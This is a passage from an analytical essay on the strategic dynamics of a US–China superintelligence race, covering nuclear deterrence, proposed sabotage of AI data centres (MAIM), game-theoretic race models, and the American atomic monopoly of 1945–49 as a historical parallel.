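The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts more weight on speed, arguing that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because weapons improved slowly enough for the other side to respond. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets could spread out their forces. The essay therefore concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give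 a state more time, which is of little use if it has no AI of its own.

The essay therefore predicts that Russia would fare worse than China, which could use its own AI to keep strengthening its forces. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI. If America and China filled their territory with self-replicating factories, Russia's economy would become insignificant beside theirs, and its government might eventually collapse as the Soviet one did. Smaller nuclear powers are even more vulnerable, because they have fewer warheads and often depend on a larger state, as North Korea does on China for food and coal.

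The Russian scenario is plausible over decades but gives little reason to expect a victory within a few years. Outgrowing a nuclear power also doesn't disarm it, since Russia kept its nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed.

A leader might also forgo a disarming strike, build overwhelming conventional forces, and then demand one concession after another, each too small to justify nuclear war. The essay acknowledges the danger that nobody can predict which demand will provoke a launch. A desperate state could also build a huge bomb designed to spread as much radioactive fallout as possible and threaten to explode it on its own territory, where missile defence would be useless against it.

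### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would stop a bid for superintelligence before it succeeded. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then use insiders or hackers to secretly corrupt training, openly attack cooling systems and power plants, and finally fire missiles at the data centres.

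The leader could bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that total costs would reach several hundred billion dollars. This would delay the leader by several years, which is the length of the lead the bunker was meant to protect. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could attack during construction.

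Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States gets superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

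Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that sabotage or the threat of it will hold the United States back. His figures also imply a 42% chance that the first two claims hold, meaning China imposes a delay of at least six months, and a 17% chance that China imposes that delay and the United States refuses to back down. A six-month delay would erase most of a seven-month lead but only a quarter of a two-year lead.

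He mainly doubts that China would be willing to act. China would have no clear line to defend, because the United States could gradually add computers and run larger training programmes. It might also expect to copy American AI soon enough to make an attack unnecessary. But a vague line can still deter, as Russia's caution about sending aircraft into NATO airspace suggests.

Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think an attack would become much more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they suggest a state might take the same risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

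Aschenbrenner shares this fear. He writes that, at least initially, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", and explains in a footnote that states will want to disable enemy AI clusters before those clusters produce missile defences or drone swarms. His argument increases the danger, because a rival that finds it convincing has the strongest reason to attack early.

### Whether the race defeats itself

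Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for an American superintelligence project. Rivals will keep pace with the project if their spies can steal from it, and may attack it if they can't. Strict security would also tend to concentrate the work in a few places, where a single strike could do more damage.

Some analysts see only three reasons why rivals might not try to stop an American superintelligence project. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States has little reason to race them. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely because it would use so much electricity and so many chips. Or rivals might expect to win, in which case the race is too close for the United States to have a comfortable lead.

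The dilemma doesn't always hold, because a rival could steal a model but lack the chips to run it, or could be too afraid of a nuclear response to attack. It applies most strongly to a plan that needs several years of undisturbed production after the rest of the world knows what is happening.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would do better to hold back than to race, as long as each trusts the other to hold back too. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that believes the other will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine. But if the only state to race got 20 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the other state did. The conclusion therefore depends on their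 view that even the winner would probably face war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result with a model in which two states compete to deploy advanced AI first. Here "preemption" means deploying before the other state, and neither can attack. If *V* is the value of the AI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, *D* the damage if it isn't, and *S* the follower's share of the benefits, the payoffs are

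leader = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe harms both states equally, so *D* cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Suppose *I* is 1, π is 80%, *D* is 100 and the follower gets nothing. Each state then wants to be first once *V* exceeds 1.25, although deployment has a negative expected value until *V* exceeds 26.25. Raising *D* to 1,000 lifts the second threshold to about 251 but leaves the first unchanged, so a larger shared disaster doesn't slow the race.

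The model's key assumption is that *S*, the follower's share of the benefits, is close to zero, which takes Aschenbrenner's conclusion as a premise. If the follower got 40% of the benefits, the value at which states start to race would rise from 1.25 to 6.25, and at 50% neither state would gain by going first. A follower whose nuclear deterrent survives would keep its independence, so its share would be well above zero. The model also assumes that waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, because the other state will deploy anyway.

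Aschenbrenner proposes a deal that would raise *S*. Once the United States is clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. He thinks China would accept because it would have no better option. By then, however, China would have passed the period when it had the most reason to attack, and it would have to trust a promise it could no longer enforce.

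### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb. It tested the first one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

For most of those four years the American arsenal was tiny.

| Middle of the year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | About 170 |

Delivery was uncertain too. In 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and a team of about 40 people needed two days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people, but that it wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender and wouldn't stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe. The American arsenal became large enough for a major attack at about the time the monopoly ended.

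The American nuclear monopoly didn't disarm the Soviet Union or prevent a confrontation. Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost a year from June 1948. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but the American government never ordered them. In the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but again didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

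Spies shortened the American lead. The first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design that Klaus Fuchs and others had passed to Moscow. The United States also badly misjudged how much time it had left. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one that August.

The American atomic monopoly is a close parallel in production, espionage and the reluctance to start a war, but copying an AI model is faster. Even with the bomb's design, the Soviet Union needed years to find uranium and build reactors, while a stolen model can run immediately on chips the thief already has. A rival with nuclear weapons is also much better protected than the Soviet Union was in 1945. Both differences make a lead in superintelligence less useful than the atomic monopoly was.

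Unlike the atomic bomb, superintelligence could keep improving the leader's weapons, which also favours Aschenbrenner. If the leader's technology advanced at ten times the ordinary pace, a four-year monopoly would open a gap of 36 years. American leaders never tried to disarm the Soviet Union, so the case doesn't show whether a determined government would have succeeded.

Soviet leaders had known about the American atomic bomb project for years through their spies, but they gave their own bomb top priority only after Hiroshima. A rival in an AI race might likewise wait for the leader's first visible success before making an all-out effort. It would then have only as long to respond as the leader still needed to turn that success into an arsenal.
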